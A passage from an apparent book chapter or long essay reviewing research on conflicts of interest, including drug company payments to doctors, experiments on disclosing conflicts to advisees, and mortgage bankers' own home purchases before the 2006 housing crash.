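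There is some evidence on two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and checks on the auditors' work. The pollution levels auditors reported fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. Attributing the jump to accuracy pay assumes that nothing else changed for these plants at the same time, which is plausible but not guaranteed by randomization. Accuracy also improved at plants under the old system if the engineers had recently checked their auditor's work elsewhere, probably because he realized they could check it at these plants too. Duflo and colleagues treat this second finding as tentative. Neither finding shows what random assignment or the central pool achieved on its own, so the experiment is good evidence for the combination but weak evidence that changing the payer would be enough. It also lasted only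 two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

Credit ratings come closer to showing the effect of changing only the payer. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This suggests that who pays matters, although the companies were not randomly assigned to have more or less business to offer, and an agency that works closely with a company may also know more about it.

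Public funding does not guarantee neutral judgment either. Some of the experts Chevalier and colleagues surveyed worked for state agencies, and Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* notes that their reporting practices were closer to those of prosecution experts than defense experts. They may have been right to be cautious about risk, or they may have been influenced by an employer that also favored one side.

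## Physicians and payments from drug companies

A drug company can bring lunch to a doctor's office, pay her to give a talk or cover the cost of a conference, but it cannot hire her to prescribe its products the way a factory in Gujarat could hire its own auditor. Her patients rely on her to choose their treatment on its merits, so she has a conflict of interest if she hopes for more of these benefits. The stake is unusual, though, because a doctor who has already eaten the lunch gains nothing more from it by prescribing the drug, and nobody has assigned her to the company's side.

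Since August 2013, US law has required drug and device companies to track what they give doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. Researchers can match these reports with prescriptions under Medicare Part D, the public program that subsidizes drugs for elderly and disabled Americans. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, counted nearly four million payments for 574 drugs between 2013 and 2015. More than 95 percent were for food, worth $16 on average. The other payments averaged $1,239 and made up most of the money.

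### Doctors who accept a meal

DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, studied four heavily promoted drugs and the doctors who had accepted meals from their makers. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*, doctors who accepted a single meal had higher odds of choosing the promoted drug over its rivals than doctors who accepted none. The odds were 1.18 times as high for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug; 1.52 times for olmesartan and 1.70 times for nebivolol, which both lower blood pressure; and 2.18 times for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing over $20, favored the drugs even more.

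An odds ratio of 2.18 can mean a small difference in prescribing. If doctors who received no meal choose desvenlafaxine for 1 percent of their prescriptions of that type, that ratio means doctors who received one choose it for about 2.2 percent.

The estimates are very precise (the 95 percent confidence interval for rosuvastatin runs from 1.17 to 1.18) because the records contain so many prescriptions. That precision doesn't correct for any earlier differences between the two groups of doctors, and DeJong and colleagues warned that they had found an association, not a cause. According to Healio (2016), they also compared payments from August to December 2013 with prescriptions from all of 2013, so some of the extra prescribing may have come before the lunch.

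The bigger problem is reverse causation. Companies monitor what doctors prescribe and send sales representatives to those who prescribe the most. In Carey and colleagues' data, doctors who later received a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9 percent more of it, measured by monthly spending, than doctors who never received one. Comparing paid and unpaid doctors at a single point in time would therefore overstate the payment's effect.

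Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, reviewed 36 studies of payments and prescribing. All of them found a link, as did 89 of the 101 separate analyses they contained. Mitchell and colleagues think the payments probably cause the extra prescribing, because 25 studies found that larger payments went with more prescribing and nine found that the payment came first. The second finding is better evidence than the first, because companies that spend the most on the doctors who already prescribe the most would produce the same pattern even if the payments changed nothing. Mitchell and colleagues also rated 21 of the 36 studies as having a serious risk of bias, and studies that found no link may have gone unpublished.

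In an earlier, more reserved review, *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* (2010), Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues could not determine whether information from drug companies raises or lowers the amount, cost or quality of prescribing.

### The same doctor before and after

Carey and colleagues dealt with reverse causation by comparing each doctor with herself. They followed 492,767 doctors month by month and estimated, for each doctor, drug and month,

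patients on the drug = A(doctor, drug) + B(drug, month) + β(months since first payment) + controls + error

A is a constant for each doctor-drug pair, and it accounts for some doctors always having prescribed that drug more than others did. B accounts for whatever affects all doctors in the same month, such as a television campaign for the drug. The controls account for payments from rival companies. β is the remaining change since the month before the first payment.

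Suppose a doctor has ten patients on a drug before her first lunch and 10.5 afterward, while a doctor who never gets a lunch goes from six patients to 6.3 over the same months. The estimated effect of the lunch is the first doctor's gain of 0.5 minus the 0.3 she would probably have gained anyway, or 0.2 patients. The four extra patients she had at the start are not counted as part of the effect.

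Before the first payment, paid and unpaid doctors followed the same trend. In the six months beginning with the payment, the number of patients on the promoted drug rose by 0.029 per doctor, or 2.2 percent. The data cover a fifth of Part D patients, so this is about one extra patient on the drug at any time for every seven doctors. Over the first year, spending on the drug rose by 7.6 percent, more than the number of patients did, because expensive drugs accounted for most of the increase. The effect had faded by about a year after the payment.

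An effect this small can still be worthwhile for a company. Carey and colleagues estimate, in a calculation they call speculative, that a year of visits and meals for one doctor costs a company $596 and brings in $3,051 of additional sales. Payments of $20 or less had almost the same effect as payments in general, raising monthly spending in the first six months by $11, compared with $12 for all payments. The two figures were bound to be close, since about 80 percent of payments are under $20, but they show that the few large payments do not account for the average effect.

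This design controls for fixed differences between doctors, but not for every kind of selection. A doctor who has just become curious about a drug may accept the lunch for that reason and would have prescribed more of it anyway, and her earlier prescriptions would show no sign of this. The estimate also reflects more than one lunch. Doctors who received a first payment received 2.8 on average over twelve months, and representatives may have made other visits and left free samples that the database doesn't record.

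Other studies of doctors over time also find increases, but of very different sizes. Medicare prescribing of cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves rose by 4 percent in the year after a payment, with a sharp increase starting in the month of the payment. Carey and colleagues cite two other studies. Agha and Zeltzer found that prescribing of blood thinners increased by about 10 percent after small payments and 65 percent after large ones. Grennan and colleagues used the fact that some hospitals ban sales representatives and others don't, and found that a meal increased cardiologists' prescribing of the promoted cholesterol drug by roughly 70 percent. A hospital's ban doesn't depend on one doctor's curiosity about one drug, so existing interest in the drug is less likely to explain the result.

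### Paid by every competitor

Some doctors argue that payments from competing companies cancel each other out. Keetley, Zakaria and colleagues (2026), in *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, studied three groups of cancer drugs, each with three competing products, and the 2,460 oncologists who regularly prescribed them between 2017 and 2019. About a third of those who prescribed CDK4/6 inhibitors, one of the groups, had received payments from the makers of all three products. The share was about a quarter for a group of leukemia drugs and 1.6 percent for the third group. These figures include payments as small as a single sandwich. When the researchers counted only doctors who had received at least $100 for each drug, the highest share fell to 9.2 percent.

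Doctors paid by all three companies prescribed differently from doctors paid by none, which should not happen if the payments cancelled out. In the breast cancer group, they prescribed the market leader, palbociclib, less often (93.5 percent of prescriptions, compared with 97.3 percent) and its rival ribociclib more often (3.3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent). In the leukemia group, they prescribed dasatinib less often (43.0 percent, compared with 52.9 percent).

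These comparisons are again between different doctors, so a company may have sought out oncologists who were already using its less popular drug. Doctors who hear from every company may also know about more of the options. The results are therefore weak evidence that competing payments bias anyone. But they don't support the claim that such payments balance each other out, and most of these oncologists had no basis for making that claim.

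Keetley and colleagues mention one finding that supports the claim. On the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration, members with ties to a single company appeared biased, while ties to several competing companies seemed to reduce the bias. A person with ties to one company may develop loyalty to it as well as earn income from it, much like the agents who valued E-Settle.

### Randomized experiments

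Few researchers have randomly assigned marketing to doctors. In a trial that Carey and colleagues describe, Adair and Holmgren (2005) sent half of 29 medical residents (doctors in specialist training) letters discouraging the use of free drug samples, and those residents used fewer samples. The result suggests that having samples in a clinic influences which drugs residents choose, but the trial was tiny, and the result could partly reflect obedience to the letter.

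Carey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Epstein and Ketcham, who gave randomly chosen doctors software showing what each drug would cost the patient and how much trouble it would be to prescribe, for example because the insurer had to approve it first. The trouble changed doctors' choices by more than the difference in choices between doctors who had and had not met a sales representative in the past month. The researchers did not randomize the sales visits, so the comparison is rough, but paperwork may influence prescribing more than marketing does.

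### What residents think of gifts

*Of principles and pens* (2001), a survey by Steinman and colleagues, asked internal medicine residents at one university about gifts from drug companies. Of the 105 who replied, 61 percent said industry promotions and contacts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought other physicians were similarly unaffected.

The two answers do not strictly contradict each other. If 61 percent of doctors really were unaffected, the other 39 percent would still make it false that physicians in general are unaffected. But the bias blind spot would produce the same pattern, and the effect Carey and colleagues measured would be nearly impossible for doctors to notice in their own prescribing. If lunches put one more patient on the drug for every seven doctors, six of the seven may have changed nothing, and the seventh has a patient for whom the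 drug was a reasonable choice.

The residents accepted gifts even when they considered them inappropriate. All 13 who objected to conference lunches had eaten them, and all 18 who objected to pens had taken them. They judged gifts mainly by price and less by educational value. But price is not a very good guide to influence if doctors prescribe more after a meal worth less than $20. More than two thirds of the residents agreed that hospitals may properly set rules on contact with the industry, so a doctor can feel immune to influence and still accept restrictions.

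In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein (2010) tested how doctors come to find gifts acceptable. They had noticed that colleagues often defended gifts by pointing to their long training, low pay and debts. They recruited 301 residents in pediatrics and family medicine for what they called a survey about quality of life and values, and randomly assigned them one of three versions. The control group began with ten questions about the acceptability of practices such as attending company-sponsored courses and accepting gifts. A second group began with questions about their hours, sleep, salary and debt. A third group answered those questions and then said whether they agreed that stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts.

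In the control group, 21.7 percent found gifts acceptable, compared with 47.5 percent of residents reminded of their sacrifices and 60.3 percent of those who also read the justification. Most residents in the third group rejected the justification, but it still seems to have affected them. The table gives the average acceptability of gifts on a scale from 1 to 5, derived from Sah and Loewenstein's regression.

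| Response to the justification | Control | Reminded of sacrifices | Reminded and offered the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected it | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Agreed or were neutral | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Residents who accepted the justification approved of gifts in every version, and those who rejected it shifted toward approval. The groups in each row are not quite comparable across columns, because 47 percent of residents agreed or were neutral when the justification came early, compared with about 31 percent when it came at the end. If the early question won over the more persuadable residents, those who still rejected the justification were the most resistant, and the shift in the top row probably understates the effect on them.

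Sah and Loewenstein think the influence may have been unconscious, since the residents became more accepting of gifts while rejecting the argument that debt justifies them. But a resident might be embarrassed to agree with that argument and still find it persuasive. The trial also measured only opinions in a survey, and nobody was offered a gift or wrote a prescription. Still, it shows that reminding people of a justification can make them more accepting of gifts, which fits Gneezy and colleagues' finding that advisers stopped giving biased advice when they had no excuse for it.

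The survey also shifted residents' sense of hardship by varying the salary categories they chose from. Within each version, some residents saw a list whose lowest category was $0 to $100,000, which put all of them near the bottom. Others saw a list that started at $0 to $20,000 and ended above $50,000, which put almost all of them higher up. Half of the first group described their working conditions as okay or worse, compared with 37 percent of the second, and residents who described them this way found gifts more acceptable.

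### Rules for one's own profession

Doctors also help to write the conflict-of-interest rules they have to follow. In an experiment published in 2012, 179 physicians, 224 financial advisers and 1,430 members of the public rated the fairness and effectiveness of a conflict-of-interest policy set in either medicine or finance. Physicians were more critical of the medical policy, financial advisers were more critical of the financial one, and the public rated the two about equally.

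The reversal excludes some simple explanations. If physicians disliked regulation in general, they would have marked down both policies, and if the medical policy were plainly worse, the public should have noticed. One innocent explanation remains, which is that people know the practical drawbacks of a rule in their own field, such as paperwork or the loss of useful contacts, and may not think of them in someone else's. The experiment also doesn't show whether the professionals believed their ratings, because someone who wants to discourage a regulation has a reason to call it ineffective. Still, it suggests discounting a profession's objections to a rule when the same people would accept that rule for others.

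### Why prescribing might rise

The studies that follow doctors over time make it unlikely that reverse causation explains the whole association. They don't show how a lunch would lead to a prescription. Sales representatives say they provide information, while critics say they buy influence. A doctor might also prescribe out of gratitude or come to think better of the drug than the evidence warrants.

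The typical payment seems too small to buy a deliberate favor. A $16 lunch is trivial next to a doctor's income, and few people would knowingly compromise a patient's care for it. Carey and colleagues also looked at five drugs whose patents expired, which let cheaper generic versions onto the market. Doctors who were returning favors might have kept their patients on the brand, but paid doctors switched to the generic at least as quickly as unpaid ones. This is only limited evidence against deliberate favors, because the companies had mostly stopped paying doctors for these drugs by the time the generics arrived, and many pharmacists can substitute a generic without asking the doctor. An earlier study by Engelberg, Parsons and Tefft, which used the distance between a doctor and a company's headquarters to predict who would be paid, found instead that payments moved doctors from generics toward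 brands. Deliberate favors also remain possible among the few doctors who earn large speaking or consulting fees, and the blood thinner study found a much bigger effect for large payments.

If visits from drug representatives mainly inform doctors, doctors should choose better drugs after a visit. Carey and colleagues tested this in three classes of drugs that have a standard measure of success, such as the reduction in cholesterol. The average effectiveness of the drugs doctors prescribed did not change noticeably after a payment, and the data exclude an average fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations. The cancer study found more spending after payments but no improvement in survival. Representatives may still teach doctors something a single average doesn't capture, such as which patients tolerate a drug best. Research by Narayanan and colleagues, cited by Carey and colleagues, suggests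 that marketing mainly informs doctors during the first 6 to 14 months of a drug's life and mainly persuades them after that. So the evidence counts against information as the main explanation for established drugs, but not for new ones.

That leaves gratitude and sincere bias, which are hard to separate because one can lead to the other. A doctor could write the same prescription for any of three reasons. She may like the representative and prescribe his drug as a favor, knowing that another would do as well. Liking him may instead lead her to read the trial results more favorably and believe her own reading. Or she may remember the drug's name first because she heard it at lunch last week, an explanation that would fit the way the effect fades within a year.

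Prescribing records can't distinguish these possibilities because they show what doctors did, not what they thought. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a review that included experiments, found 19 studies up to July 2016. All 19 measured prescribing, but only one measured physicians' knowledge and one their beliefs. A direct test would combine two laboratory methods by randomly assigning doctors to hear the same presentation with or without a free lunch, then paying both groups for accurate private estimates of how well the drug had done in trials. If the lunch raised the estimates, the bias would be sincere, but if it raised only the prescriptions, gratitude or memory would be the better explanation.

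## Advisers who disclose their conflict of interest

Anyone can look up which American doctors take money from drug companies, but the doctors may still take it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure and that some include nothing else. Disclosure protects listeners if they can estimate how much the conflict has biased the advice and correct for it, and if the disclosure does no harm of its own. Experiments suggest that listeners often correct too little and that advisers sometimes give worse advice once they have disclosed.

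### A jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full figures. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or listeners. In each of six rounds, an adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. A listener received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Listeners earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value and nothing for a guess more than $5 off.

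The advisers worked under one of three conditions:

- **No conflict.** The adviser earned more when the listener's guess was accurate, and the listener knew this.
- **Undisclosed conflict.** The adviser earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50, and the listener did not know.
- **Disclosed conflict.** The adviser had the same incentive to push the guess up, and a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the listener so.

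Advisers also gave the experimenter a private judgment of each jar and could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. The table shows averages per round.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Listener's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
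| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Cain and colleagues claim that advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure and that listeners discount biased advice too little. In this experiment, advice rose by $4.00 after disclosure, a significant difference. Listeners discounted the advice more, widening the gap between the average advice and the average guess from $3.35 to $6.02, but this offset only two thirds of the extra exaggeration.

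The effect on earnings is less certain. With disclosure, listeners earned 34 cents less a round (p = .052) and advisers earned 36 cents more (p = .07), and both differences just miss the usual threshold for significance. Listeners' guesses were further from the truth because some were much too high and others much too low. The average guess after a disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. People tend to underestimate the value of a jar of coins, so inflated advice could accidentally move a listener closer to the right answer, and sensibly discounting it could move her further away.

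### Houses in Pittsburgh

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, replaced the jars with houses, whose prices people could judge better. In the version Cain describes, 261 people took part, and the listeners guessed the sale prices of four houses near the campus. Advisers also saw the sale prices of comparable houses and the tax office's valuation of each house. Each listener kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand.

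| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Listener's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Listener's earnings | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

Advisers again exaggerated more after a disclosure, and this time listeners' earnings fell significantly, by more than a third. The advisers' gain and the rise in the average guess could be due to chance.

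The houses sold for about $190,400 on average. Without a disclosure, the advice was about $45,800 too high and listeners' guesses were about $30,800 too high, so listeners removed a third of the excess. With a disclosure, the advice was about $65,000 too high and the guesses about $39,200 too high, so they removed two fifths. The warning made listeners discount the advice more, but they would have had to remove more than half of the excess to end up no worse off on average than people who received no warning.

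Listeners may discount too little because a number, once heard, is hard to ignore. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up. Others read that the person was trying to push it down, that the number was random, or that its source might have had a motive. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. The experiment had no adviser who could react to the warning, so the result concerns only listeners.

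Loewenstein and colleagues report that in one of the 2011 studies, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. The second opinion helped only when listeners knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly skewed, and both opinions arrived together. A patient who asks another doctor a month later would not meet the last condition.

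### A direct replication

In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the house experiment with small changes to the listeners' part. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. She found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. But when she pooled her data with the original data, listeners earned less after a disclosure.

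FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. That is fair for the claim about advisers, but the evidence on listeners is much weaker. Sah writes that the original study had also found little or no effect on listeners, although Cain's dissertation reports significantly heavier discounting and lower earnings. Disclosure leads advisers to give higher advice and listeners to discount it more. The harm to listeners is the difference between these two changes, and that difference can be small and hard to measure even when both changes are large.

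### Why a warning could make advice worse

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure. One is strategic exaggeration, in which the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and raises it to compensate. An adviser who wants a listener to guess $25 will suggest about $28 if he expects her to take off 10 percent, and about $33 if he expects the disclosure to make her take off 25 percent.

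The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel entitled to give biased advice once they have warned the listener. Many advisers hold back because misleading someone feels wrong, but after a disclosure they may feel that the listener can look after herself.

Strategic exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. As Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge, an adviser who cared only about money would exaggerate as far as he profitably could even without a disclosure. Something must hold advisers back when they don't disclose, such as conscience or a fear that the listener will dismiss an absurd figure. Disclosure may weaken the restraint of conscience, but it could strengthen that fear by making listeners more suspicious.

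In the first of the 2011 studies, many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected a forewarned listener to reject an obvious exaggeration. In the second study, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence of moral licensing. It shows that people hold this attitude, but not that they would act on it.

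Research on moral licensing in general gives only modest support. It usually concerns people who behave well and then allow themselves to behave badly. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and Chinn, 2025) combined many such experiments and found a small average effect (0.18 standard deviations). The support was strong only when other people were watching. But the advisers in the coin and house experiments had no choice about disclosing, so disclosure was not a good deed that could license bad behavior. They may instead have felt free to give biased advice because they thought the listener knew about their conflict of interest.

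### Conflicts an adviser can refuse

Unlike the advisers in these experiments, many real advisers can give up their conflict of interest, and a disclosure rule gives them a reason to do so. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this. Advisers knew exactly how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, while listeners saw only nine of the 900 dots. A listener earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within ten. In the first experiment, every adviser earned $5 if the listener's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. In the other two, advisers chose whether to be paid $10 for an estimate at least 100 too high or $5 for an accurate one.

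| | Advisers with a conflict | Average excess in the advice (dots) | Listeners within ten dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, unavoidable conflict** | | | |
| No disclosure | 100% | 29 | 28% |
| Mandatory disclosure | 100% | 92 | 13% |
| **Second experiment, avoidable conflict** | | | |
| No disclosure | 63% | 62 | 14% |
| Mandatory disclosure | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| **Third experiment, avoidable conflict** | | | |
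| No disclosure | 39% | 57 | 30% |
| Mandatory disclosure | 16% | 23 | 51% |

When advisers could not refuse the conflict, disclosure made their advice worse, as in the earlier studies. When they could refuse it, fewer accepted it if they would have to disclose it, and listeners did better. In the third experiment, some advisers could also choose whether to disclose, and their results were close to those under mandatory disclosure. All 65 who refused the conflict told their listeners they had done so, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed it.

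Advice improved because some advisers refused the conflict of interest. In the third experiment, those who kept it gave advice about 140 dots too high in every condition. A disclosure rule would therefore improve advice much less in jobs where advisers can't refuse the conflict.

Most of the advisers who refused the conflict in the second experiment gave ethical reasons, and refusing cost them money (they earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted). Their stated reasons may be more flattering than their real ones, but profit alone does not easily explain the choice. The choice was also unusually clear, because an adviser who knows the right answer knows he will have to lie to collect the $10. A doctor who thinks a speaking fee will not affect her judgment has less reason to turn it down, although she may still dislike having to admit it.

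### Reputation, penalties and professional norms

Letting listeners choose their adviser might keep advisers honest. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) tested this with 72 people, half as experts and half as investors. In each round, experts estimated the value of two jars of coins from photographs. Each investor saw two experts' average ratings from earlier rounds, hired one of them, read his estimates, chose a jar and rated him from one to five stars. An expert earned 75 cents for each investor who hired him and another 50 cents if the investor chose jar A. In half the sessions, investors knew about the 50-cent payment.

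The experts saw many of the jars twice, once as jar A and once as jar B, which let the researchers compare their estimates of the same jar. Without a disclosure, experts valued the same jar 11 cents lower when it was jar A than when it was jar B, which is no sign of bias. With a disclosure, they valued it 52 cents higher as jar A. Concern for their reputation seems to have kept the experts honest only when there was no disclosure.

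The second half of that conclusion needs more evidence. The 52-cent difference is significant in a simple test (p = .01), but not in an analysis that accounts for the similarity among each expert's estimates (p = .10). The claim also requires the lean toward jar A to be larger with a disclosure than without one. Based on Deck and Tracy's regression, it was about 63 cents larger, with a standard error of about 37 cents, so the difference could be due to chance.

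Three other lines of research found that disclosure can reduce bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments by Koch and Schmidt in which disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. In experiments by Church and Kuang, it did so when investors could punish an adviser. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure reminds advisers of what is expected of them. In her studies, disclosure reduced bias where the norm was to put clients first and increased it where the norm was to look after oneself.

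Cain and Banker reply that these experiments make lying unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, and many gave advice outside it. Listeners then often learned from feedback that the adviser had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an investor who chose to punish bad advice always succeeded. Some of Sah's medical advisers knew that the option they recommended was clearly worse, while her financial advisers could plausibly have believed their advice. Cain and Banker say that when she removed that difference, the results showed only that medical norms reduce intentional lying.

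Cain has a stake in this dispute because his own experiments are being challenged, but Deck and Tracy's results fit his argument. Investors in their study learned the true value of the jar they chose but only a rough figure for the other, so an expert could favor jar A without anyone being able to prove it. Disclosure did not help in that setting. In the coin experiment, listeners learned the true values in the last three rounds but did no better as a result.

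### How much of this concerns sincere bias

Very little of the extra exaggeration that follows disclosure appears in what advisers say they believe. In the coin experiment, disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 but the advisers' private estimates by only 16 cents. In the house experiment, it raised the advice by $19,256 and the private estimates by $734. Each change in private estimates was about 4 percent of the change in advice, and neither was significant. The advisers who counted dots knew the right answer, so any who inflated it on purpose were lying. The evidence that disclosure makes advice worse is therefore almost entirely evidence of strategic distortion. Deck and Tracy's study is a possible exception, because they did not collect private estimates, and a 52-cent bias about a jar that is hard to value could be sincere.

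The house experiment also suggests that money alone changes beliefs little. The 77 advisers with a conflict knew from the start that a high guess would pay them, and their public advice was $30,000 to $50,000 higher than that of the 49 advisers without one. Yet their private estimates were only about $1,800 higher. Allowing for chance, the true difference in private estimates is unlikely to be more than about $6,000. Moore and colleagues' agents, by contrast, worked for a buyer or a seller and believed much of what they had said. The house advisers had a financial stake but didn't represent either side. They may also have had less need to deceive themselves, because they had good evidence about the prices and were willing to contradict it openly.

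This weakens Cain and Banker's argument that, because real doctors are usually biased without intending it, experiments about obvious lies make disclosure look better than it is. In the coin and house experiments, advisers could plausibly deny lying, which protected them from exposure but did not make them sincere. Those experiments show that disclosure can encourage lies that are hard to detect, but not how it affects advisers who believe what they say.

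The two proposed mechanisms would probably affect a sincere adviser differently. If a surgeon earns money from an operation but honestly thinks her patient needs it, moral licensing would probably have little effect, because she does not feel that she is misleading him. But if she expects her disclosure to make him doubt good advice, she might still exaggerate the benefits and regard this as correcting his mistake.

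### Pressure to follow advice one distrusts

Disclosure can also affect listeners whether or not the adviser is sincere. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments from *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) in which people chose between two die rolls with different prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much as roll B on average, and about 92 percent of people in a pilot test preferred it. Conflicted advisers received a die roll of their own only if the chooser picked B.

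When a conflicted adviser recommended B, 52 percent of choosers followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, compared with 81 percent if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

The researchers give two explanations. The first, which they call insinuation anxiety, is that people don't want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption by rejecting advice after a disclosure. The second, the panhandler effect, is that people find it hard to refuse someone who has openly told them what he wants. Reluctance to look unhelpful mattered more than concern for the adviser. Choosers were less likely to follow the bad advice if they could decide in private or had time to think, and far less likely if they learned about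 the conflict secretly from someone else.

In a related study, people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending one of two treatments. Those who heard him say that he would gain financially trusted him less but felt more uncomfortable turning the recommendation down. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found the same discomfort in three experiments with medical scenarios and in a field experiment with money at stake. It appeared even when the disclosed conflict was not financial. Deck and Tracy's investors may have felt a similar pressure. Given the same estimates, those who knew about the expert's bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the jar that paid him.

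These findings suggest that a written notice from a third party, read before the appointment, would be safer than disclosure by the doctor in person. Patients would still have to judge how much to discount the advice, but they would feel freer to reject it.

### Disclosure rules outside the laboratory

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts between 2014 and 2018. The trial randomly determined whether reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. According to *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon University news report (Maderer, 2019), the declarations did not change the reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of the research, even when authors had reported conflicts. This could mean that experts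 ignore such warnings, or that they judged the methods directly and found no reason to mark a paper down because of who had paid for it.

Studies of laws that require disclosure of payments to doctors have mixed results. Deck and Tracy cite one that found fewer prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and cholesterol drugs after Massachusetts introduced such a law. Prescriptions fell for generic as well as brand-name drugs, so the law may have done more than reduce the influence of the companies that paid. Another study found that the federal disclosure law barely changed the average payment, and that companies paid more money to fewer doctors. A third found that where states published the payments, they fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

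The small payments fit what Sah and Loewenstein found when advisers could refuse a conflict. The large ones do not fit their suggestion that disclosure discourages doctors more strongly from taking bigger gifts, since bigger gifts do more damage to their reputations. For some doctors, the appeal of a larger payment apparently outweighed the added embarrassment. Patients may have contributed little to that embarrassment. In a 2019 study that Deck and Tracy also cite, disclosing doctors' financial ties made patients more aware of them but did not change how much they trusted their doctors or whether they kept their appointments.

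## Finance professionals and employees judging their own business

The advisers in the laboratory had only a few dollars at stake when they judged the jars of coins, and only for a short time. A mortgage trader's income may depend on house prices for years, and an employee with shares may rely on one company for both her wages and her savings. Researchers cannot randomly assign careers, so selection could explain almost everything they observe about such people. But they can study how people judge a business they know well when they have far more at stake.

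### Mortgage managers who bought second homes

House prices in twenty large US metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent by 2011. Wall Street helped fuel the boom by turning mortgages into securities and selling them to investors. Many people have since suspected that the bankers involved knew prices would fall. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

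"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" uses public records to compare the home purchases and sales of three groups. The first is 400 managers who worked on mortgage securities, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, drawn from the guest list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006. The other two are 400 stock analysts at similar financial firms who did not cover homebuilders, and 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not specialize in real estate. A manager who expected a crash should have sold a spare home during the boom, or at least not bought one.

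| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Second homes bought or moves to a more expensive home, per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010, compared with keeping the homes owned in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

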